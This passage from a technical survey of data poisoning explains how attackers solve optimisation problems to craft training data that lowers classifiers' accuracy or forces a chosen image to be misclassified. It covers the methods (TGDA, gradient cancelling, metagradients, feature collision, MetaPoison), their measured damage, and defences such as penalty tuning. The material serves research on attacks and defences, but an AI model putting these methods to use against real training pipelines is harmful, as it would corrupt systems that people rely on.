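The experiments used eight two-class datasets, with 30 per cent of each for training. $\lambda$ was set to 1, and the poisoned labels alternated between the classes. To find attacks, the researchers ran a local solver on the version with the S-shaped curve from five random starting points, and repeated this for five splits of the data. The five starts together took 0.73 seconds or less on average for seven of the datasets. Spambase took between 8 and 68 seconds, depending on the budget.

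The table shows the average drop in test accuracy from these attacks. The last two columns give the gap at a 5 per cent budget on one split of each dataset, first with the simple bound and then with the new formulation.

| Data | Accuracy lost, 5% poison (points) | Accuracy lost, 20% poison (points) | Gap, simple bound | Gap, new formulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 227.1% | 62.0% |
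| Smarket (share prices) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| fgl (glass fragments) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| College (universities) | 14.4 | 18.5 | 66.4% | 23.1% |
| OJ (choice of brand) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 55.3% | 19.9% |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 45.6% | 18.3% |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Spambase was the most vulnerable at 5 per cent poison. More poison raised the attacker's objective from about 908 at the smallest budget to 998 at the largest, but hardly lowered accuracy further, because a higher loss does not always mean more errors. Accuracy also does not capture all the damage. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, and on Spambase it was close to zero with at least 10 per cent poison.

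The clean model was right only 51.2 per cent of the time on Smarket, so it had almost no accuracy to lose, which makes the dataset look resistant. The gap between the best attack and the upper bound is small for the same reason. The best attack gives an average clean loss of about 0.70, slightly worse than guessing, and the upper bound is not much higher. A small gap therefore does not by itself show that an attack is powerful or that a model is safe.

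### No proof within an hour

For the global search, Costa and colleagues gave the open-source solver SCIP one hour for each of 128 runs, covering every combination of eight datasets, four budgets, two formulations and two sets of limits on the variables. No run ended with a proof that the attack it found was optimal.

The new formulation still helped. It let the solver improve on the simple bound in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, whereas the direct formulation, which keeps the S-shaped curve, never did. The largest gap was 78.3 per cent with the new formulation and 227 per cent with the direct one, while the smallest was 4.2 per cent with both. With the tighter limits on the variables, the new formulation reduced the gap by a median factor of 1.6 and at best by a factor of 4.35. The improvement shrank as the budget grew, probably because each extra poisoned example adds more products.

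The direct formulation was better at finding attacks. With the tighter limits, it found one in all 32 cases, while the new formulation found one in only 24. The researchers therefore measured every gap against the best attack from any of the four methods.

A large gap can mean that a much worse attack exists or that the upper bound is too high. On Biopsy with 5 per cent poison, three of the four methods reached the same clean loss, 45.55, which suggests that this attack may be close to the worst possible. Their agreement does not prove this, and the dual bound of 73.8 rules out only losses more than 62 per cent higher.

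It is also clear why the upper bounds would be loose, since wide variable ranges allow large errors in the relaxed products. The researchers computed tighter ranges for many variables before starting the solver, but this hardly narrowed the ranges for the poisoned examples' variables. The range for $a_k$ remained practically 0 to 1 in every case. On Spambase, the range for $\theta \cdot x_k$ was 353 units wide, although the loss curve bends mostly within a few units of zero.

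Finding an attack and bounding all attacks thus support different claims. The Spambase attack shows that a small share of poison can ruin this spam filter, whether or not a better attack exists. The Biopsy attack lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but a stronger one might exist, so the result doesn't show that the cancer classifier is safe. Even a gap of zero between the attack and the bound would limit only the clean training loss, for this penalty and these poisoned labels. Covering every choice of labels for the 69 poisoned examples on Spambase would mean solving another 69 problems, since only the number of examples with each label matters.

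The dual bounds also have small numerical weaknesses. The tighter variable limits come from a solver with finite accuracy, and the new formulation keeps every $a$ slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Both probably have little effect, but a formal certificate would have to account for them.

### Linear regression and categories

The attacker's problem is also non-convex in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. The trained parameters have an exact formula, but it involves the inverse of a matrix that contains the poison. Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2026), in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, studied an attacker who picks features to raise the squared error on the clean training data. According to Costa and colleagues, the attacks did better than an earlier method.

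Categorical features make the problem even harder because they have no meaningful values between categories such as "nurse" and "welder". In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) represent each such feature as a group of yes-or-no variables, of which only one may be "yes". They also replace training with its optimality condition and calculate limits on the learner's parameters to speed up the solver. Even so, Costa and colleagues report that the method could solve only toy examples to global optimality, and that the team used a heuristic for the rest.

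With three categorical features of five values each, a poisoned example can take 125 forms, and ten such examples can be combined in more than 360 trillion ways, even ignoring order. Costa and colleagues avoided searching through such combinations by using only numerical features and allowing poison that may not correspond to any real record. The extra freedom can only help the attacker, so their upper bounds also hold for realistic poison.

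### What complexity theory can settle

Nobody has a fast method for solving bilevel problems in general, because they are NP-hard. This means that a fast method for them would also solve a large family of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which no fast method is known. Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all the functions are linear. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved in 1992 that they are strongly NP-hard, meaning that they stay hard even if all the numbers involved are small.

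A bilevel problem can force yes-or-no choices even when all its formulas are linear. Suppose the leader chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest $y$ with $y \le x$ and $y \le 1 - x$. The follower's answer is the smaller of $x$ and $1 - x$, which is zero only if $x$ is 0 or 1. If the leader's objective penalises positive $y$ heavily enough, the leader must choose one of those two values. With many such variables, an exact bilevel solver could solve logic puzzles.

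Bolte, Le, Pauwels and Vaiter showed in 2024 that the difficulty of bilevel problems with polynomial functions can go beyond NP. Even checking a proposed solution may be hard, because it means solving the inner problem. Strict min-max problems are not always easier. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that when the function is neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising player, and constraints link the two players, finding even an approximate local solution is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method.

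These results show that no fast method solves every problem in a whole class unless P = NP, but a particular poisoning problem may have structure that the worst cases lack. For instance, the learner in the min-max bound had a convex loss, which made the upper bound a convex problem. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has no constraints on its parameters, and its solution changes smoothly with the data, so the example above does not carry over directly. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) calls its poisoning problem strongly NP-hard, but cites a textbook on bilevel optimisation for this rather than proving it for poisoning.

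Some poisoning problems are NP-hard even with a trivial learner. Suppose the learner takes the mean of its data and the attacker wants a particular mean. If the attacker may add any value within a wide enough range, simple arithmetic gives the answer. If the attacker must instead pick exactly $k$ values from a list of whole numbers, the task is to find $k$ numbers on the list with a given sum, which is a version of the NP-hard subset-sum problem. The difficulty can therefore depend on which poisons are permitted. This version is not strongly NP-hard, since dynamic programming solves it quickly when the numbers are small.

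Hardness also doesn't determine how long one particular dataset takes, because solvers often handle individual instances of NP-hard problems quickly. The 128 unfinished runs are direct evidence about eight datasets, one solver and a one-hour limit, and a better relaxation could still close some of the gaps.

### A defender who tunes the penalty

All these attacks assume that the learner uses the same penalty $\lambda$ regardless of the data. But learners often tune $\lambda$ by training with several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. If the held-out data are clean, tuning can undo part of the attack.

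The effect shows up in a one-parameter model. Let nine clean training values all be 1, let the attacker add one value $z$ between 0 and 20, and let the learner minimise half the squared error plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$. The solution is

$$
\theta^* = \frac{9 + z}{10 + \lambda} .
$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker does best with $z = 20$, which moves $\theta^*$ to 2.9, an error of 1.9. A learner with a clean validation value of 1 would respond to this poison by setting $\lambda = 19$, which brings $\theta^*$ back to 1. An attacker who expects this response chooses $z = 0$ instead, which moves $\theta^*$ to 0.9. The penalty can only shrink $\theta^*$, so it cannot correct this error of 0.1. Tuning $\lambda$ therefore changes the best attack and reduces the damage from 1.9 to 0.1.

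Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the general problem as

$$
\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L(\theta^*; D_{\text{val}})
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\theta^* \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta} \; L(\theta; D \cup D_p) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .
$$

The defender chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the validation loss, and the attacker chooses the poison to maximise the same loss, so the outer problem is a strict min-max problem. Training remains a separate inner problem. The attacker knows the validation data but cannot change them.

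In this formula the defender commits to $\lambda$ before the attacker moves, although a learner normally tunes after receiving the data. In the one-parameter model, a defender who has to choose first does best with $\lambda = 9$, and the attacker can then cause an error of 0.53 instead of 0.1. The algorithm in both papers updates the poison and $\lambda$ together, following the hypergradient upwards for the poison and downwards for $\lambda$. It searches for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by a small move, but such a point is not guaranteed to be a global solution.

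The 2020 experiments used 512 training images, 171 validation images and up to 85 poisoned ones. In one test, the target was a neural network with 266,433 parameters that separated dogs from fish. When the network had almost no penalty, its test error rose to 12 per cent with the largest number of poisoned images. When each layer had its own tuned penalty, the error rose moderately and levelled off once poisoned images made up about 10 per cent of the data. A large fixed penalty also kept the error stable, but made the network less accurate when there was no attack.

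Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, repeated the comparison with 5,000 training images and replaced up to 35 per cent of them with poison. They attacked logistic regression and small neural networks on three pairs of image classes, and also tested an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the parameters. For logistic regression, a penalty tuned on clean training data gave little protection because it was too weak once poison was added. With a penalty tuned on trusted validation data during the attack, errors rose only moderately, and accuracy on clean data stayed close to that of a model with no penalty. The tuned penalty grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off. It helped the neural networks even more than logistic regression, probably because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to change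 its decision boundary.

More trusted validation data did not always help the defender. The attacker in these tests optimises against the same validation set, and a larger set makes the poison work better on new images. When the penalty was tuned, a smaller validation set led to lower test error on two of the three image pairs and higher error on the third.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that testing attacks against learners with a fixed penalty makes the learners look more fragile than they are. The direction of the effect is convincing because it appears for both kinds of penalty and both kinds of model, but its size is less certain. Attacking a learner that retunes its penalty is a harder optimisation problem, so some of the fall in damage may come from weaker attacks rather than stronger defence. The defender also needs validation data that the attacker has not touched.

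The same reservation applies to the large accuracy losses on Spambase and Banknote, where $\lambda$ was 1 throughout. The loss there is a sum over examples, so a fixed $\lambda$ also has relatively less effect as the training set grows. A defender who tuned the penalty on trusted data might have lost less accuracy, but nobody has computed gaps for that version of the problem on these datasets. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work, and it is unclear whether tuning would help against such attacks, because one wrong answer on a chosen input barely changes the average validation loss.

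## Lowering an image classifier's accuracy with a small share of poisoned data

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has exactly one solution for each training set, and an equation describes it. Neural networks lack this property, and for several years attackers who controlled a few per cent of a network's training data could lower its accuracy by only a few percentage points. Better methods for solving the attacker's optimisation problem have since done far more damage with a similar share of poison, which suggests that the early attacks failed because of poor solvers rather than because networks resist untargeted poisoning.

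### What breaks when the model is a network

A network's training loss has many minima, so even if an attacker designs poison that makes one of them harmful, the retrained network may settle in a different one.

The implicit hypergradient used against SVMs is also hard to compute for a neural network, because the Hessian is too large to invert. Iterative solvers that use Hessian-vector products avoid the inversion, but they are slow and inaccurate when the loss is almost flat in some directions, as a network's loss often is. The formula also requires the network to be trained to a minimum, and training usually stops before that point.

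Unrolling doesn't require a minimum. It treats training as a chain of steps,

$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta_t),
$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and differentiates each step with respect to the poison:

$$
J_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, J_t - \eta M_t .
$$

Here $J_t$ is the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $D_p$, $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$, and $M_t$ is the poison's effect on the gradient of the training loss at that step. The first term carries forward the poison's effect from earlier steps, and the second adds its effect on the current step.

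In the one-parameter model with nine clean zeros and one poisoned value $z$, the slope is $10\theta - z$. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\theta$ starting at zero, each step gives $\theta_{t+1} = 0.5\,\theta_t + 0.05z$. After three steps $\theta = 0.0875z$, so its derivative with respect to $z$ is 0.0875, compared with 0.1 if training were completed. Unrolling gives the correct derivative for the training that took place, even if it stopped early.

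The drawback is memory use. Working backwards from the attacker's objective to the first training step takes the least computation, but it requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. A network with 10 million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, so storing 10,000 steps of its training would take 400 gigabytes.

### Retracing the training steps

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this storage with back-gradient optimisation. The attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps, then goes backwards through them, recovering the earlier parameters at each step and adding that step's contribution to the hypergradient. The attacker keeps only the current parameters and two running totals. Logistic regression on MNIST needed 60 steps, and a small network for detecting spam needed 200.

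The published algorithm reverses training only approximately. In the one-parameter model with $z = 10$, the third training step moves $\theta$ from 0.75 to 0.875. The learner subtracted the gradient at 0.75, but the algorithm adds back the gradient at 0.875, so it arrives at 0.8125 instead of 0.75. Smaller steps reduce this error. The attacker could instead solve for the earlier value exactly, but each training step in this model halves the distance to the minimum, so each step back doubles any rounding error. After fifty steps back, the rounding error is about a quadrillion times as large.

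The method did work on small networks. The spam detector had one hidden layer of ten units and only 100 training emails. When 15 per cent of the training data was poisoned, its error rate rose to as much as 25 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for two linear classifiers.

Ten optimised images hardly affected a convolutional digit classifier with more than 450,000 parameters, and ten randomly mislabelled images had no substantial effect either. Optimisation made a clear difference with logistic regression, where the optimised images raised the error rate by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.1 for mislabelled ones.

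The changes to the network's poisoned images were invisible to the eye. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that this reflects the shape of the network's decision function, since tiny changes to an input can also fool a trained network. But these images did little harm, so the changes could equally have been invisible because the search had barely moved from its starting point. The team describes its finding that deep networks are more resilient as preliminary and based on a limited experiment.

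### Attacker and learner take turns

In back-gradient optimisation, the attacker changes one poisoned image at a time and trains a new model after every change. In total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the attacker and a simulated learner instead take turns making a few steps each. A second network generates the poison, so the attacker can produce tens of thousands of images in one pass.

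Taking turns fails if each player follows the gradient of its own objective with the other's choice held fixed, because the attacker's gradient is then zero. In TGDA, the attacker, as leader, therefore follows the implicit hypergradient, while the learner, as follower, continues to lower its training loss. The attacker computes the hypergradient at the learner's current parameters without waiting for training to finish, so it is only approximate until the learner has adjusted to the current poisoned data. To measure the damage, the researchers discard the simulated learner and train a new model on the clean and poisoned data.

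TGDA was at least ten times faster than earlier attacks, but the damage remained small. With poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only 4.76 points even when there was as much poison as clean data.

### Choosing a damaged model first

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compares TGDA with a method that changes a network's parameters directly, without any poison. It reports that TGDA changed the MNIST network's parameters by 74 per cent of their original size, while a direct change of 50 per cent lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Much less accurate models therefore exist at least as close to the clean model as the one TGDA found, but this does not show that any training data would produce them.

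Their attack, gradient cancelling, starts from such a damaged model and looks for data that would make the learner stay there. With $g_D(\theta)$ for the average gradient of the loss on the clean data, $g_{D_p}(\theta)$ for the average on the poison, and $\varepsilon$ for the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the target is stationary if

$$
g_D(\theta_{\text{target}}) + \varepsilon\, g_{D_p}(\theta_{\text{target}}) = 0 .
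$$

The attacker changes the features of the poisoned examples to minimise the squared length of the left side. In the one-parameter model with a target of 0.4, the nine clean zeros have a total gradient of $3.6$ and the poisoned value has a gradient of $0.4 - z$, so the gradients sum to zero when $z = 4$.

Because the target stays fixed, the attacker never has to train a model or compute a hypergradient while optimising the poison. The idea refines an earlier attack by Koh and colleagues. Lu and colleagues extended it to any smooth loss and used much more damaging targets.

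Even when the target is a stationary point, the attack can fail against a network, because the learner starts from its own initial parameters and may end at a different stationary point. The method also does not check whether the target is a minimum. The researchers therefore measured the damage by retraining each network from scratch.

### How much poison a target requires

With a given budget of poisoned data, an attacker cannot reach some targets, whatever poison they choose. Lu and colleagues derive the exact minimum budget needed to reach a target for a two-class linear model with logistic loss.

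Let $t$ be the target model's score on a poisoned example, positive if the model agrees with the example's label. Training on this example pushes the parameters along their own direction by $t/(1+e^t)$, which makes the model more confident when positive and less confident when negative. The positive push is weak when $t$ is near zero, because the example lies close to the decision boundary, and when $t$ is large, because the model already fits the example and the gradient is tiny. It peaks at about 0.278, when $t \approx 1.28$.

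If a damaged model confidently misclassifies many clean examples, the clean data push it strongly towards lower confidence. The poison has to balance this push, and no poisoned example can contribute more than 0.278. The minimum budget is therefore

$$
\tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\theta_{\text{target}} \cdot g_D(\theta_{\text{target}})}{0.278},\; 0 \right\}.
$$

No poison can make the target stationary if the budget is below $\tau$, but some poison can above it, provided the attacker may choose any features. Lu and colleagues tested this on an artificial set of 200 points, using target models that misclassify every point. The attack lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to zero only once the budget reached $\tau$.

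A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how high the threshold can be. Suppose there are two positive clean examples and one negative one, arranged so that the trained model gives every input a 2/3 probability of being positive. The attacker wants to raise that probability to 4/5. Adding two suitably placed positive examples achieves this, since four of the five examples are then positive, but the poison equals 67 per cent of the clean data. The theorem puts the minimum at just over 66 per cent, so no attack could succeed with much less poison.

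By contrast, a target that gives every input a probability of 0.59 has a threshold of zero, because it is less confident than the clean model. Yet all three models classify every input as positive. The attacker can therefore lower the threshold by scaling down the target's parameters, which leaves its classifications unchanged. For logistic regression on MNIST, halving the parameters lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54, and the accuracy lost at a 3 per cent budget rose from 23 to 44 points with the same solver.

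In linear regression with squared error, any share of poisoned data can move the model to any target unless the data are limited, because a single example can pull on the model as hard as the attacker likes if it lies far enough away.

For networks, and for more than two classes, the corresponding condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. With ten classes, the proven minimum is about a quarter of the two-class value, but Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it predicted their results better. The two-class value is not a strict limit in this setting, since TGDA had produced one logistic regression model using as much poison as clean data, although the two-class formula gives that model a threshold of 2.33.

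### Larger losses, with some impossible pixels

The next table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker adds poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of the clean data. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNets are a standard family of deep image classifiers.

| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Lost to TGDA | Lost to gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
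| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 |

The two-class thresholds for these targets ranged from 0.98 to 2.48, so fully reaching a target would take about as much poison as clean data, or more. The 3 per cent budget was far too small for that, but moving the learner part of the way was still harmful. The theorem limits which models an attacker can reach, but a high threshold for one target does not rule out damage from moving the learner towards it.

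However, the poison behind these figures could contain pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped it to the range of clean MNIST images, the drop in accuracy with the same share of poisoned data shrank from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the fully connected network, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. A learner who checks that pixel values are valid would remove much of the attack's advantage.

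Defences also helped. Sever, which removes training examples with unusual gradients, reduced the unclipped attack's damage to logistic regression from about 23 to 13 points. Taking a vote among 1,200 models trained on separate parts of the data reduced a weaker attack's damage to the convolutional network from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But voting lowered accuracy by 3.6 points even without poison, more than the attack lowered it on the undefended network.

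### Differentiating through the whole training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues returned to the original bilevel problem and to unrolling in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). A metagradient is the gradient of some measure of a trained model with respect to a choice made before training. When that choice is the poisoned data, the metagradient is the hypergradient.

They reject retracing because even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues had assumed that gradient descent with a fixed step size was. Rounding errors are another problem. Their algorithm, REPLAY, recovers earlier parameters by running training forwards again from a saved point. This works if training is deterministic, so they fix the data order and all other random choices.

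REPLAY divides the training run into $k$ segments and saves only the training state at the start of each. To recover the parameters inside a segment, it reruns that segment and divides it in the same way. For $T$ training steps, the number of saved states grows as $k \log_k T$, and training runs $1 + \log_k T$ times. With 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, REPLAY saves roughly 30 states instead of 1,000 but runs training about four times. The gradient is exact, apart from rounding, and the method works for models with billions of parameters.

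Engstrom and colleagues found that, for standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. A slight change to some training images can make a long training run end with quite different parameters, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of even a small change.

To test whether a training procedure has this problem, they train a model three times, once on the original data, once with a small random change to the pixels of 1,000 images, and once with twice that change. If a parameter moves in the same direction during both halves of the change, its response is regular. They average this agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that move most, to get a score between $-1$ and $1$.

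They then adjusted the procedure until the score was high. They put the normalisation layers before the non-linear functions instead of after them, replaced max pooling with average pooling, and divided the final layer's output by 10. Wider networks also helped. The smoothest procedures were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones. The smoother a procedure was, the further metagradients could raise the validation loss.

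### A thousand images out of forty thousand

In the attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5 per cent. The attacker could set the pixels in these images to any valid values, so the poisoned images did not have to resemble the originals. The attacker could also change the labels.

In each round, the researchers trained a network from new random parameters on newly shuffled data, computed the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images, and moved every poisoned pixel in the direction that raised this loss. Changing the initial parameters and data order each round prevents the poison from depending on one particular minimum of the training loss.

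Test accuracy fell from 92.4 to 78 per cent, below the 83 per cent that a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data. The 14-point fall is almost six times the share of poisoned data. Engstrom and colleagues note that lowering accuracy by more than the attacker's share of the data had proved difficult in earlier attacks.

Under the same limits, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.73 points for CIFAR-10 in 2023, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement that pixel values be valid.

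That is probably the main reason, but there may be others. On MNIST, the poison still did about half to three-fifths of its damage after clipping, whereas here it did almost none. The two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks and slightly different budgets. Replacing images instead of adding them is unlikely to matter, because Lu and colleagues tried both on MNIST and the results differed by at most 0.25 points. The labels may explain part of metagradients' lead, since the 2023 form of gradient cancelling leaves them unchanged.

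A real attacker cannot make the learner use a smooth training procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues added the finished poison to the training data of a corresponding ordinary, unsmoothed network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. This drop was about four points smaller than the smoothed network's, but still more than two-thirds as large.

### The price of a hypergradient in 2026

Differentiating through training takes much more computation than training itself. The backward pass through each training step takes two to three times as much work as an ordinary one, and REPLAY repeats the training run several times for every update of the poison. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* instead reduces the computation needed for the implicit hypergradient.

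KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between a network's layers and approximates the curvature within each layer by combining two small matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. KFAC replaces this block with two matrices of a million entries each, which a computer can invert directly.

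The usual alternatives solve the linear system step by step and stop early to save time. In a test on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples, ten steps of the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative solver, left a relative error of 7.8 per cent. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which is equivalent to unrolling a single training step, left an error of 49 per cent. KFAC left an error of 0.8 per cent, but linear regression suits it unusually well because KFAC's approximation is exact for that problem.

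The researchers then replaced TGDA's original Hessian calculation with KFAC. The table gives the accuracy lost with 3 per cent poison, in percentage points averaged over five runs, and the hours needed to produce the poison. The mislabelling column shows the effect of changing labels by a fixed rule, without optimisation.

| Data and model | Mislabelling | Original TGDA | TGDA with KFAC | Hours, original | Hours, KFAC |
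|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.52 | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 0.05 | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.17 | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

The KFAC approximation made the attack stronger as well as faster. This can happen because the original calculation also has to approximate the solution of the linear system, and apparently does so less well. BOME, a method that avoids second derivatives, took about as long as KFAC but lowered accuracy by no more than 2.22 points on any of the three models.

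These models are still small. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 64.3 per cent before the attack, compared with about 92 per cent for the networks that Engstrom and colleagues poisoned. Even so, producing the poison took more than six hours.

### Were the networks robust, or the solvers weak?

Much of the apparent robustness of image classifiers to poisoning came from weak solvers. On MNIST, 3 per cent poison lowered the accuracy of a fully connected network by about 1.5 points with the original TGDA, 4 points with KFAC and 6 with unclipped gradient cancelling. The poison budget and type of network were the same for all three attacks. Only the method of finding the poison differed, except that unclipped gradient cancelling could also use invalid pixel values. On CIFAR-10, metagradients caused more than ten times as much damage as gradient cancelling within the same pixel limits.

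Even for logistic regression, where training has no bad local minima, the solvers are far from the best attack. TGDA with KFAC, the strongest bilevel solver in that comparison, lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, while gradient cancelling with clipped poison lowered it by 11. A solver that does only half of the achievable damage on a convex model is unlikely to come close to the worst case on networks.

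Networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression in every comparison on MNIST at this budget, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* interprets its own results as a sign that more complex models are less vulnerable. The same pattern would appear if hypergradients were less accurate for networks. Direct changes to the parameters support this explanation. When the change was as large as the parameters themselves, accuracy fell by 71 points for logistic regression, 67 for the fully connected network and 86 for the convolutional network. A network is therefore about as fragile as the simpler model once its parameters move, but moving them through the data seems harder.

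The evidence for robustness to ordinary labelling errors is better. Mislabelling 3 per cent of the data lowered the accuracy of the two networks in the KFAC experiment by less than 0.2 points, which is some reassurance about careless annotators. It is no reassurance about attackers, because metagradients lowered accuracy by 14 points with 2.5 per cent poison, and wrong labels alone would probably explain very little of that drop.

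The metagradient attacker knew the training data and procedure, and the experiment used small images and only 12 passes through the data. An attacker who knew less might do much less damage, and larger datasets might behave differently. But nobody has shown that 78 per cent is the lowest accuracy an attacker could achieve with those 1,000 images, and the min-max bound and the voting certificates do not apply to this kind of learner.

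## Making a network misclassify one chosen image

An attacker who wants a single wrong answer does not need to lower a network's overall accuracy. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the first study of this targeted poisoning appeared in 2017 and concerned support vector machines trained on streams of data. By 2020, researchers could make a newly trained neural network misclassify a chosen photograph by slightly altering 1 per cent or less of its training images.

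The attacker still minimises the loss on the pair $(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$, but can only choose $P$ training images and add a small change $\Delta_i$ to each, with $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, leaving every label as it was. The norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is typically 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a budget of 1 per cent means $P = 500$. If $x_t$ shows a bird and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is "dog", the poisons are usually photographs of dogs that still look like dogs.

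Without these limits, the attacker could add the bird to the training data with the label "dog". Most networks are flexible enough to memorise the wrong label, but anyone who checked the data would notice it. Clean-label attacks try to cause the same misclassification with images that pass inspection. Nobody can compute $\theta^*(D_p)$ exactly for a network, so each method replaces it with something easier to compute.

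### Feature collision: leaving training out

An image classifier typically turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then applies a linear classifier to them. Developers often take the first part, $f$, from a network that somebody else has trained, and train only the last layer on their own data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack for this situation. The attacker starts from a base image $b$ of the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and solves

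$$
x_p = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2 .
$$

The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the chosen image, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image. The objective does not include the trained parameters $\theta^*$, so the attacker never has to simulate training.

The attack works because the learner has to fit the poison's "dog" label. Training moves the last layer's boundary until the poison lies on the "dog" side, and the bird usually ends up there too because it has almost the same features.

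Both terms can be small at once because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a feature simply added some of these values and subtracted the rest, changing each value by 8, about 3 per cent of its range, could move the feature by 24,576.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of dogs and fish with 1,800 clean training images. They made one poisoned image for each of 1,099 chosen images, and every attack succeeded, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The task was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. It could therefore fit the poisoned image without misclassifying the other examples.

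A single poison failed when the learner retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features again resembled those of its own class, while the chosen image's features stayed the same. To keep the poison's features close to the chosen image's, the researchers used 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the chosen image into each. About 60 per cent of attacks on bird images then produced the label "dog".

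Even in that test, the victim started from pretrained parameters. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried feature collision on networks trained from random parameters, and it never succeeded. Leaving out the inner problem therefore works only if the victim's features stay close to the ones the attacker used.

### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison brings back the inner problem but shortens it to two training steps. The attacker unrolls these steps on a surrogate model, taking its parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_2$, and changes the poison in the direction that lowers the loss on $(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$ at $\theta_2$.

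Two steps are a tiny part of a training run and rarely change the surrogate's prediction. Huang and colleagues used a loss that drops below zero when the chosen image receives the adversarial label. In one test, the average loss over the surrogates fell from about 9 to 4 and then levelled off. The same poison still worked on victim networks trained to the end, because its small effects accumulated over thousands of steps.

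The larger difficulty is that poison made for a single surrogate fits that model's parameters too closely and does not work on others. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training:

$$
\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{24} \sum_{m=1}^{24} L\big(\{(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})\},\, \theta_2^{(m)}\big).
$$

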